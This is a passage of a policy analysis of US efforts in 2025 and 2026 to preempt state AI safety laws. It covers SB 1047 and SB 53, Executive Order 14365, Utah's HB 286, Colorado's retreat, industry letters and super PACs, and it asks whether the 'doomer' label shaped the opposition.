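State officials from both parties also objected. In May, 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress to defend state laws against AI-generated sexual images, deceptive election deepfakes, spam calls and the use of algorithms to set rents. In late June, 17 Republican governors, led by Trump's former press secretary, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium because it would take away the states' power to protect their citizens.

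The "doomer" label was almost useless against these opponents. A governor can want to punish people for making sexual deepfakes of teenagers without believing that AI will kill everyone, and it was hard to portray Sanders as part of a left-wing plot. Because the moratorium would have blocked nearly every kind of state AI law, it gave people who had never taken part in the argument over catastrophic risk a reason to fight it. A moratorium limited to laws such as SB 53 would have faced fewer opponents, and they would have been easier to caricature.

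In a speech before the vote, Cruz tried to discredit the moratorium's opponents by associating them with people and groups who he said hated it. According to the Associated Press, he named China, Governor Newsom, the leader of a teachers' union, and transgender and left-wing groups that he said wanted to use state laws to "mandate woke AI". He presumably chose the opponents Republican senators disliked most, and he did not name effective altruists or people worried about extinction.

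Some of the people who helped defeat the moratorium wanted AI stopped, or soon would. Steve Bannon campaigned against the moratorium that summer and signed the call to prohibit superintelligence in October. His influence over Trump's supporters probably made it easier for Republicans to oppose the White House. A prominent supporter of a ban therefore helped protect moderate state laws. The attempt to associate those laws with doomers did not save the moratorium or visibly change its text.

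### The second attempt

By November 19, 2025, Republicans were again circulating language to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump endorsed the idea on social media on November 18. He called for one federal standard instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", warned that China would otherwise catch up, and accused some states of forcing diversity ideology into AI models. He too mentioned the Black George Washington, but he did not mention doomers, effective altruism or anyone's wish to pause AI.

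Congressional leaders dropped the plan in early December after objections from both parties. By then the White House was preparing to act alone.

### The leaked order and the signed one

A draft executive order that leaked the same week as Trump's post described SB 53 as a complex and burdensome disclosure law that rested on pure speculation about catastrophic risk. It also said that state safety standards had been inspired by people pursuing regulatory capture through fear. This was the "doomer" argument in more formal language, and it closely resembled an October post in which Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

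Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14365, on December 11. It omits the draft's references to SB 53 and its passage about fear. The only state law it singles out is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the draft had also criticized. According to the order, that law might force AI models to give false answers to avoid treating protected groups differently. The order also makes three general complaints about state laws: they form a patchwork that is especially hard on startups, they push developers to build ideological bias into models, and they sometimes regulate business outside the state's borders.

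The administration has not explained the changes. It may have thought that "woke" AI would anger more of its supporters than a disclosure law would. It may also have wanted to avoid arguing that catastrophic risks are imaginary, since its own AI plan of July 2025 had called for testing models for national security risks. A simpler reason could be legal, since consumer protection law offers a possible basis for a complaint about false answers but not for one about the motives of a law's supporters.

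Whatever the reason, the deletion changed very little about what the order does. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the attorney general had to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws also became ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband program. Neither measure exempts SB 53 or laws like it. The administration adopted this policy without the accusation about fear, which is good evidence that the policy did not depend on it.

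The defeat of the moratorium influenced the order more clearly than the "doomer" label did. Trump asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure, and governments' own purchases of AI. Blackburn and the governors had shown how much opposition a threat to child protection laws could provoke.

An executive order can't preempt state law by itself. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote four days after the signing that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The task force would have to persuade judges that a particular state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal law. The threat to withhold money could work faster, since a state might drop a bill rather than risk losing the money.

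### Sacks at Davos

The clearest case of a senior official using a demand for a halt against ordinary state laws came in January 2026, when Sacks spoke with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026) reports that Sacks feared a "fit of pessimism" from people who wanted to overregulate AI, and that one of his examples was Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a data center moratorium the month before. Sacks then said that with "1,200 different AI laws in the states" holding back innovation, the country could lose the AI race.

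Sanders wanted to stop construction of new data centers across the country. State AI laws mostly deal with matters such as deepfakes, chatbots, hiring software and, in a few cases, safety plans for the largest models. None of these laws limits how many data centers a company can build. Sacks attributed both to the same mood, which made it possible to oppose a disclosure rule without discussing whether companies should have to disclose anything.

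Sacks's figure of 1,200 was also misleading. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that favors preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. His figure is close to the number of bills and about nine times the number of new laws. Most bills in any legislature fail, and many of those that pass create study groups or cover only the state's own agencies.

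Sanders was a convenient example for a Republican official, but Bove notes that Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, also wanted more limits on data center construction that December. Objections to data centers often concern electricity bills, water and noise, so Sanders's demand drew on a much broader movement than the one that wants to halt AI for fear of human extinction.

In his Davos remarks, Sacks, who helped make federal policy, plainly linked state AI laws to a demand for a halt. But Trump had signed the order against state laws on December 11, before Sanders made his call, so Sanders's proposal could not have caused the order. Sacks used the proposal to defend a policy he already had.

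### The Utah bill

Three weeks after Davos, the White House intervened against a single state bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House of Representatives and a former sales manager at Google, had written HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes its main requirements:

- It covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserved its strictest requirements for companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more.
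- These companies had to publish a safety plan.
- They also had to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors were likely to reach.
- They had to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days.
- Whistleblowers could sue.

The bill closely resembled SB 53, with the same two thresholds and normal deadline for reports. It contained no licensing system and no power to stop a training run. It would have required nothing of a startup with ten employees.

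On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. It was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill and considered it "unfixable", The Next Web reported. A Utah House committee had approved the bill without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate. Keith (2026) writes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia withdrew it. Sponsors often withdraw bills that have no chance of passing, so both accounts may be accurate.

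The White House called Fiefia's bill "unfixable" but did not ask for a higher threshold, a longer deadline or a narrower right to sue, any of which would have suggested what it disliked. The patchwork argument is weak here because the bill matched California's law so closely that a company that had already written a safety plan for California could have used most of it in Utah. The White House most likely objected to any state regulation of AI developers, particularly from a Republican state that others might copy.

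The bill's critics tried to associate it with the "doomer" movement. The conservative Bull Moose Project listed Utah among the states where the "EA network" was allegedly copying SB 53. But the quoted parts of the White House letter, the document most likely to have changed senators' minds, contain no such accusation. A letter from a president of their own party would have worried Republican senators whatever it argued. Two months earlier, Trump had also threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

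The bill does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with voters. In June he challenged a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote. A local primary depends on many things besides AI, but the result suggests that a Republican could oppose the White House on this subject and still win. Fiefia plans to introduce the bill again in 2027.

By September, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, was also asking Congress for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports. *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026) contrasts his position with that of Trump, who called concerns about AI a "HOAX" and thought the only safeguard needed was a president with a "high IQ". "Hoax" was a broader label than "doomer" because it dismissed everyone's concerns about AI, including those of Republican governors.

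### The House proposals of 2026

The White House published the outline of a federal law on March 20, 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people used AI.

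Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plans would have had to cover the danger that a model might evade human oversight inside the company. Fines could have reached $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

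Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. California would also have lost its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of its law on watermarks.

Obernolte and Trahan's public case for the draft had nothing in common with the previous year's podcast. Obernolte wanted a clear federal framework that would encourage innovation and protect Americans from "emerging risks". Trahan said AI's threats to security, safety and jobs were "here and growing by the day". Because they were proposing to make companies plan for catastrophic risk, neither could easily have called it a fantasy of doomers.

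The draft's critics included groups that worry about the same risks. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought its federal rules were too weak to justify displacing state ones. On June 16, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that technology companies would use the three-year clause to challenge many kinds of state laws in court. Their fear was reasonable, because lawyers can argue over whether a rule about chatbots for children regulates a model's development or its use.

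Obernolte and Trahan then took the safety rules out of the larger draft and introduced them on July 23 as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would have prevented states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting, which cover most of SB 53 and HB 286. It would not have affected general laws, rules for companies that use AI or protections for minors.

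A narrow preemption clause like this one is in some ways more dangerous to state safety laws than the moratorium was. Musicians, child safety groups and most attorneys general have little reason to object to it, so the laws' remaining defenders are mainly people worried about catastrophic risk, whom the "doomer" label fits best. Yet the bill's sponsors did not use the label, probably because they needed votes from people who share that worry.

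### Counting the arguments

The table compares eight prominent statements by people who wanted to limit state AI laws. It includes the main official texts and the remarks where the "doomer" argument is easiest to find, but it is not a complete sample.

| Date | Statement | Main arguments | Attack on people who fear AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | *All-In* podcast and Sacks's posts | China, "woke" AI | Yes |
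| July 2025 | Cruz's speech before the vote | China, "woke" AI | No |
| November 2025 | Trump's post | Patchwork, China, "woke" AI | No |
| November 2025 | Leaked draft order | Single national policy, foreign rivals, "woke" AI | Yes, without the word "doomer" |
| December 2025 | Signed order | Patchwork, foreign rivals, startups, "woke" AI | No |
| January 2026 | Sacks at Davos | Number of state laws, China | Yes, as "pessimism" |
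| June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan | Single national framework, American leadership | No |
| December 2026 | Matt Schruers of CCIA | Patchwork, small businesses | No |

Competition with other countries appears in seven of the eight, the argument for uniform national rules in six, "woke" AI in five and an attack on fearful people in three. Sacks made two of those three attacks, and the third, in the leaked draft, repeats his argument about Anthropic almost word for word. The "doomer" argument in the federal campaign came largely from Sacks, who was influential. Cruz and Trump, who had to win over Republican politicians and voters, preferred to talk about "woke" AI.

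The complaint about "woke" AI also led to more government action. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about the accuracy of AI. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's would be preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. The administration has produced no comparable legal theory about laws inspired by doomers, and it is hard to imagine one, since courts do not strike down a reporting rule because its supporters' fears were excessive.

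### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has still not preempted state AI laws. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September without reaching the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that week that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

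ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them not to. Colorado is a partial exception, because it replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

The November elections made broad preemption less likely. Democrats won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses from AI, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, none of which depends on a fear of extinction. But Trump can still veto bills, as Londono notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290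 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republicans to join them.

On November 19, Trahan announced that she had changed the FRONTIER Act to set a floor for state laws instead of a ceiling. If the federal rule gave companies 15 days to report an accident, for example, a state could require a report within three days, which a ceiling would have prevented. A state law that allowed 30 days would give way to the federal rule. Trahan has published a summary of the new version but not its full text. She has not settled who would decide whether a state's law is more protective when it is stricter than the federal rule in some respects and looser in others.

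A federal floor would remove most of the threat to SB 53 but also most of what the industry hoped to gain. CCIA estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94 percent, was extra tax revenue that CCIA expected from faster AI adoption. That portion depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much growth would follow without them.

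CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a more convincing example at a panel in Washington on December 1. According to Keith, he pointed to state laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do so. He argued that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said, adding that the aim was a harmonized national approach. These are serious objections to some state laws, but they are weak objections to safety rules that apply only to the few companies able to train the largest models.

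Fiefia, on the same panel, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government if states kept control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He still opposed a three-year freeze, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. All three panelists agreed that AI needed more oversight, and in Keith's account nobody attributed state laws to doomers.

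## Does industry fight state AI laws that have nothing to do with catastrophe?

Businesses have fought state bills on biased software, automated firing and children's chatbots with many of the arguments they used against SB 1047. None of these bills came from people who wanted to stop AI. If the "doomer" label had been the main cause of resistance to SB 1047, these bills should have met much less resistance, because the label fits them so badly.

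### What the formal letters argued

Nine formal letters from the summer of 2024 show what organized opponents of SB 1047 told officials in writing. The earliest, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, came from a group of think tanks and individuals. In August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), OpenAI (2024) and Engine (2024), a nonprofit that lobbies for startups, wrote to Senator Wiener. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom, as did SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer electronics companies, and a coalition that included NetChoice. The California Chamber of Commerce led two more coalition letters. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) went to legislators before the Assembly vote, and CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom for a veto in September.

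| Sender | Main arguments | Extinction, EA or a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | Liability, compliance costs, open models, confusing thresholds | No |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Startups, liability, vagueness, open models, China, interstate commerce | No |
| Engine | Startups, liability, open models, patchwork | No |
| OpenAI | Federal rules, China, talent leaving California | No |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Duplication of federal work, open models, small businesses | No |
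| CalChamber, August | Liability, open models, patchwork, customers' privacy | No |
| NetChoice | Rules on development instead of misuse, theoretical harms, costs | Extinction only |
| SIIA and CTA | No testing standards, liability, federal rules, companies leaving | No |
| CalChamber, September | The August arguments, lost tax revenue | No |

Seven of the nine letters include objections to liability for what other people do with a model, and six include objections about harm to open models. None mentions effective altruism or a pause. Only the NetChoice coalition's letter refers to extinction, citing research that concluded language models "pose no existential threat to humanity". The signers disputed the danger without criticizing the people who believed in it. CalChamber came close to doing so in September, when it asked Newsom not to let "hyperbolic statements" push him into hasty policy,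 but it didn't name anyone.

In June 2024, staff of a California State Assembly committee wrote an official analysis of SB 1047 that quoted the 2023 pause letter at length, including its central demand. They presented the letter as a response to "existential risks" that made regulation urgent. Opponents could easily have told legislators that the state's own analysis connected the bill to people who wanted AI paused. Eight of the nine letters came after this analysis, and none of them made that point.

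The biggest companies' letters seem to have been similar. Google predicted that SB 1047 would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. In a five-page letter, Meta objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Microsoft also wrote to lawmakers. More than 130 startup founders joined Y Combinator in warning that the bill's vague wording could "kill California tech". The Markup noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, which would have cost them far less than its rules on testing and liability.

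Andreessen Horowitz used very different language in its letter than in public. Marc Andreessen had talked of a cult. The firm's chief legal officer did not repeat this in the fourteen-page letter, and complained that Wiener had called the firm fearmongers.

Lawyers and trade associations may keep insults out of formal letters out of habit, so the letters don't show whether they used the label in private. But some of the arguments they put in writing changed the bill or reappeared in the governor's reasons for vetoing it.

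### Which arguments reached the bill and the veto

An early version of SB 1047 let developers avoid most of its duties if they could show, before training a model, that it would have no dangerous capabilities. CalChamber objected that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. It said this catch-22 "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether", which amounted to calling SB 1047 a ban. CalChamber exaggerated, because a developer without the exemption could still have trained the model by following the safety rules. But CalChamber was objecting to a specific clause that legislators could change, and the Assembly committee removed the exemption. The committee didn't give business everything it wanted, since the same amendments made outside audits mandatory and tightened the rule against releasing dangerous models.

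Newsom's veto message also repeated an argument from CalChamber's letters. In August and September, CalChamber complained that the bill was not only too broad but also too narrow, because cheaper and more efficient models could cause critical harms "unchecked". This is close to Newsom's point about a false sense of security. Scott Alexander had doubted that anyone opposed SB 1047 because it didn't cover small models, but CalChamber, California's main business lobby, had made this argument in writing, alongside its complaint that the bill would hurt small companies. Newsom may have reached his view independently, but the letters are a much more plausible source for it than anything written about doomers.

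The letters also raised serious objections to SB 1047's thresholds that had nothing to do with anyone's motives. The R Street coalition pointed out that as computing prices fell, the bill would treat similar companies differently. If one company trained a model in January for $110 million and a competitor trained an equally capable one in July for $95 million, the bill would have covered only the first. Andreessen Horowitz worried about the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, since developers were using 4.1 times as much computing power each year. At that rate, a company that trained its largest model with 10²⁵ operations would pass the threshold in about 20 months. The firm compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s whose limits for "supercomputers" would now cover a smartphone.

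The firm's claim that the bill would soon cover many startups was weaker. The firm noted that several startups had raised well over $100 million, but coverage depended on the cost of the computing power used to train one model, not on a company's total funding.

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that SB 1047 interfered with interstate commerce and tried to regulate developers outside California. President Trump made a similar complaint in his December 2025 executive order. Opponents could use this constitutional argument in court, unlike the accusation about doomers.

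OpenAI supported the bill's aim of making frontier AI safe but wanted the federal government to handle it. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). By September 2026, however, OpenAI had asked California to toughen a state law it once fought, according to Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026). Stan thinks the industry cares most about who writes the rules, and that this determines whether it prefers Washington or the states.

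### Would rules on the use of AI be more welcome?

Several of the letters proposed that governments regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. CalChamber objected that SB 1047 regulated "the technology itself". Engine preferred rules for harmful outputs or high-risk applications. OpenAI accepted that states could write targeted laws on hiring bias and deepfakes.

States have proposed many AI laws that have nothing to do with catastrophe, so this principle can be tested. The six bills below, on discrimination, employment and children, led to some of the largest fights over AI outside the debate about catastrophic risk.

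| Bill | What it would have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Required care, impact assessments and notices for AI used in important decisions about people | Signed in 2024, delayed, then replaced by a weaker law in 2026 |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Imposed similar duties | Vetoed in March 2025 |
| Connecticut SB 2 | Imposed similar duties in its 2024 version, fewer in 2025 | Passed the Senate in both years but got no House vote |
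| Texas HB 1709 | Imposed similar duties | Abandoned for a much narrower bill, which became law in 2025 |
| California SB 7 | Made employers disclose automated decision tools and stopped them from firing people by software alone | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| California AB 1064 | Kept companion chatbots away from children if they could foreseeably encourage serious harm | Vetoed in October 2025 |

### Colorado's long retreat

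In May 2024, the same month the California Senate passed SB 1047, Colorado passed SB 24-205, which covered decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and education. If a bank used software to decide who could borrow money, the bank and the software's developer would both have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The bank would also have had to run a risk management program, assess the software's effects and tell applicants about the software. Applicants the software rejected could have corrected wrong data and appealed. Only the state attorney general could have enforced the law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), though businesses feared that private lawyers would find a way to sue over the law's ambiguities.

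Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the Colorado law but worried that a patchwork of state rules would hamper innovation, and he asked the legislature to revise the law before it took effect. Companies warned that it would make technology firms avoid doing business in the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Google and OpenAI made much the same prediction about SB 1047 that summer.

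Colorado legislators couldn't agree on changes to the law in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, they postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. On April 27, 2026, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026). Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, four days later, and Polis signed it on May 14.

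The lawsuit probably sped up the retreat but didn't start it. The replacement used recommendations from a group that Polis had convened the previous fall, after more than a year of negotiation between consumer advocates and business. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described support for the replacement as broad and bipartisan. Its sponsors included Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, who had also sponsored the original law.

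The new law, due to take effect in January 2027, keeps some of the original's protections. When automated tools "materially influence" an important decision, companies still have transparency and documentation duties and consumers still have rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). But legislators dropped the duty of care meant to prevent discrimination, the impact assessments and the risk management programs. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that the law limits developers' liability to uses they intended, marketed or contracted for. This addresses the complaint about liability for other people's misuse, which seven of the nine letters against SB 1047 had made. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticized the bill for removing important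 safety and testing requirements.

Nobody could plausibly have blamed ban advocates for Colorado's law. Musk, who heads the company that sued, had signed the pause letter himself. The Trump administration instead attacked the law as a source of "woke" AI. Polis didn't need to link the law to ban advocates or "woke" AI to want it changed, and he had asked for changes before Trump returned to office.

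### Virginia, Connecticut and Texas

In February 2025, Virginia's legislature passed a bill similar to Colorado's. Its opponents included Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that had also signed the NetChoice coalition's letter against SB 1047. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on March 24. He argued that the state would lose jobs and investment, that the bill's rigid rules would not suit a fast-changing industry, and that small firms without large legal departments would suffer most. He also thought that laws on discrimination and privacy already protected people.

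These arguments resemble those made against SB 1047, although that bill exempted nearly all small companies and Virginia's dealt with ordinary business decisions. The complaint about small firms was more convincing in Virginia, because a small company that used AI to screen job applicants could have had new duties without training a model.

In Connecticut, the Democratic state senator James Maroney spent two years trying to pass his AI bill, SB 2. The Senate approved it in 2024, but Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened a veto and the House never voted. Lamont worried that regulating before other states did would drive companies away, and business groups had similar concerns about costs and competitiveness. Maroney removed many of the requirements in 2025, and the Senate passed the new version 32 to 4. Lamont still objected to its rules for private companies, and the House again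 did not vote.

In December 2024, Texas Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, introduced HB 1709, with duties of care and impact assessments much like Colorado's. Critics on the right and in the industry called it heavy, European-style regulation. In March 2025, before either chamber had voted on it, Capriglione replaced it with a narrower bill, HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed that June.

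HB 149 mostly forbids companies to build or use AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. The state has to prove intent, so if a company's hiring software rejected older applicants far more often than younger ones, that difference alone would not break the law. HB 1709 would have required the company to look for such effects and take reasonable care to prevent them. HB 149 also gives companies 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue.

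The comparison with Europe worked much like the "doomer" label, because it let critics condemn a bill by linking it to something Texan Republicans already disliked. The NetChoice coalition had also invoked Europe in its letter about SB 1047, when it told Newsom not to follow Europe's "tech-skeptical lead". But unlike the "doomer" label, calling a bill European makes a claim about its text, which anyone can check against the European law.

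### Workers and children in California

The closest comparisons with SB 1047 are other California bills, because the same governor decided whether to sign them and many of the same groups lobbied him. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote one of them, SB 7, with the backing of the California Labor Federation. Supporters called it the No Robo Bosses Act. An employer would have had to tell workers when it used automated tools to make decisions about their jobs. It could not have relied on software alone to discipline or fire anyone, and a person would have had to review decisions based mainly on the software's recommendations.

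CalChamber led the opposition and argued that the bill was too broad and would be expensive for employers of every size. Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025. He shared McNerney's concern about abuses but thought the notice requirements would apply even to harmless tools, such as scheduling software. He also pointed to new state privacy rules that already covered part of the problem.

On the same day, he vetoed AB 1064, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on companion chatbots for children. Its opponents had used many of the arguments from the fight over SB 1047. That summer, trade groups led by CCIA (2025) told legislators that the bill's vague definitions and unclear compliance burdens would "thwart innovation". They also argued that it would violate children's First Amendment right to receive information, and compared it to a California law on violent video games that the US Supreme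 Court had struck down. In September, after further amendments, a coalition that again included CCIA (2025) asked Newsom to veto the bill because of its "vague and ambiguous definitions" and "unreasonable knowledge standards". Newsom said the bill was so broad that it might keep minors from using the chatbots at all, and he signed a milder chatbot law instead.

CCIA also described the case for AB 1064 as "evidence-free moral concerns about the impact of chatbots on children". By then a mother in Florida had sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. One lawsuit doesn't show how common such harm is, but "evidence-free" was too strong. The phrase closely resembles the claim that SB 1047 was about hypothetical risks, so opponents of AI bills evidently call fears baseless even when those fears are about chatbots harming teenagers.

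Even labeling rules have met some of the same objections. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to help people recognize AI-made images, video and audio. In 2026 legislators considered amending it through SB 1000. GitHub, Mozilla and other companies objected that part of the law conflicted with the principles of open-source licenses, according to a critical template letter by Software Freedom Conservancy (2026). Mozilla had also worried about open models in 2024, so the concern was probably sincere.

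Newsom vetoed the bills on firing and chatbots two weeks after he signed SB 53. Of the three, SB 53 had the clearest connection to fears of catastrophe and asked the least of ordinary businesses. If he had mainly been afraid of being associated with doomers, he would have found it easier to sign the other two.

### Was the opposition to SB 1047 stronger?

SB 1047 did provoke unusual anger. The Markup reported that none of California's dozens of AI bills that year had attracted more disdain from big technology companies, founders and investors. CalChamber told Newsom that the opponents were the widest range of interests ever to unite against an AI bill. CalChamber had reason to exaggerate, but Colorado's bill drew far less national attention when it passed that May. The label may therefore have made the opposition larger or angrier, even if companies would have opposed SB 1047 without it.

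Liability more likely explains the difference. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told The Markup that the companies were worried about liability, which "is alien to tech." SB 1047 threatened the largest AI developers and, indirectly, the investors whose startups built on their open models. These people had money and large audiences. Colorado's duties fell partly on banks, landlords and employers, who had less reason to start a national campaign about the future of AI. Much of the industry's hostility disappeared when SB 53 dropped most of the burden SB 1047 would have imposed.

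Many of SB 1047's opponents were groups that routinely oppose regulation in Sacramento. The Assembly committee's analysis listed 19 organizations against the bill and two more that would oppose it unless it was amended. Besides technology groups, the list included associations of land title companies, fuel retailers and firms that supply traffic barricades. These businesses had little at stake in an argument about human extinction, and probably joined because CalChamber asked them to or because they dislike any new liability.

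The six comparison bills are not a fair sample of state AI laws. They are well known because they caused large fights, while many of the AI bills that states enacted in 2025 met little opposition. They also differ from SB 1047 in whom they regulated, what compliance would have cost and who supported them. A better test would compare two nearly identical bills from similar states, where only one bill had supporters who wanted a pause. Without such a pair, the comparison can show that bills fail for ordinary business reasons, but not whether the label lost SB 1047 a few additional votes or made the governor slightly more doubtful.

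Academic research on AI lobbying doesn't fill this gap. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences regulation. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academics. The study covers the channels that experts considered important, but not the arguments that lobbyists made through them. Someone could measure the label's role better by coding a large sample of letters, testimony and advertisements about many AI bills, including ones that passed quietly.

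### The precedent of privacy law

Some of the same companies had already fought state privacy laws, in a debate that was not about human extinction. In 2018, Google, Facebook and several telecommunications companies each gave $200,000 to a campaign against a privacy initiative that was heading for California's ballot. The legislature quickly passed a privacy law of its own, and the initiative's backer withdrew it in return. According to The Markup, Wiener reminded startup founders in 2024 that people in technology had said "everyone was going to leave California" if that law passed, and added, "That did not happen." Technology companies then complained about a patchwork of state laws and asked Congress for one national privacy law that would override them. In the meantime, they supported milder state laws. Reuters reported that Amazon drafted the privacy law that Virginia passed in 2021.

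The privacy fight also shows that companies may accept a moderate law when they fear a stricter one. Something similar happened with children's chatbots in 2026, when Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks proposed another bill, AB 2023, and a ballot initiative was a possible alternative. A coalition led by CalChamber (2026) still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but called it "an important step in the right direction". The coalition said it preferred legislation to ballot initiatives, which give businesses less chance to influence the text.

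## What did the industry's super PACs say when they needed votes?

Lobbyists write letters to persuade a few hundred officials, but the people who pay for election advertisements choose arguments they expect to persuade voters. In August 2025, several investors who had opposed SB 1047 helped set up Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports candidates who favor light regulation of AI. Its staff repeatedly linked their main target, a New York legislator, to doomers when they spoke to reporters, but most of the advertisements they bought were about other things.

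### Two networks

The founding backers of the super PAC network Leading the Future pledged more than $100 million. They included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investor Ron Conway, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analytics company Palantir. The network wants one national AI law that would preempt state laws. It spends on Democratic races through Think Big and on Republican races through American Mission. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that one of the network's stated goals at launch was to counter "doomer" voices.

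The network's model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, is also Fairshake's spokesman. Fairshake's advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency, and Piper (2026) argues in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Fairshake succeeded because most voters paid little attention to the subject.

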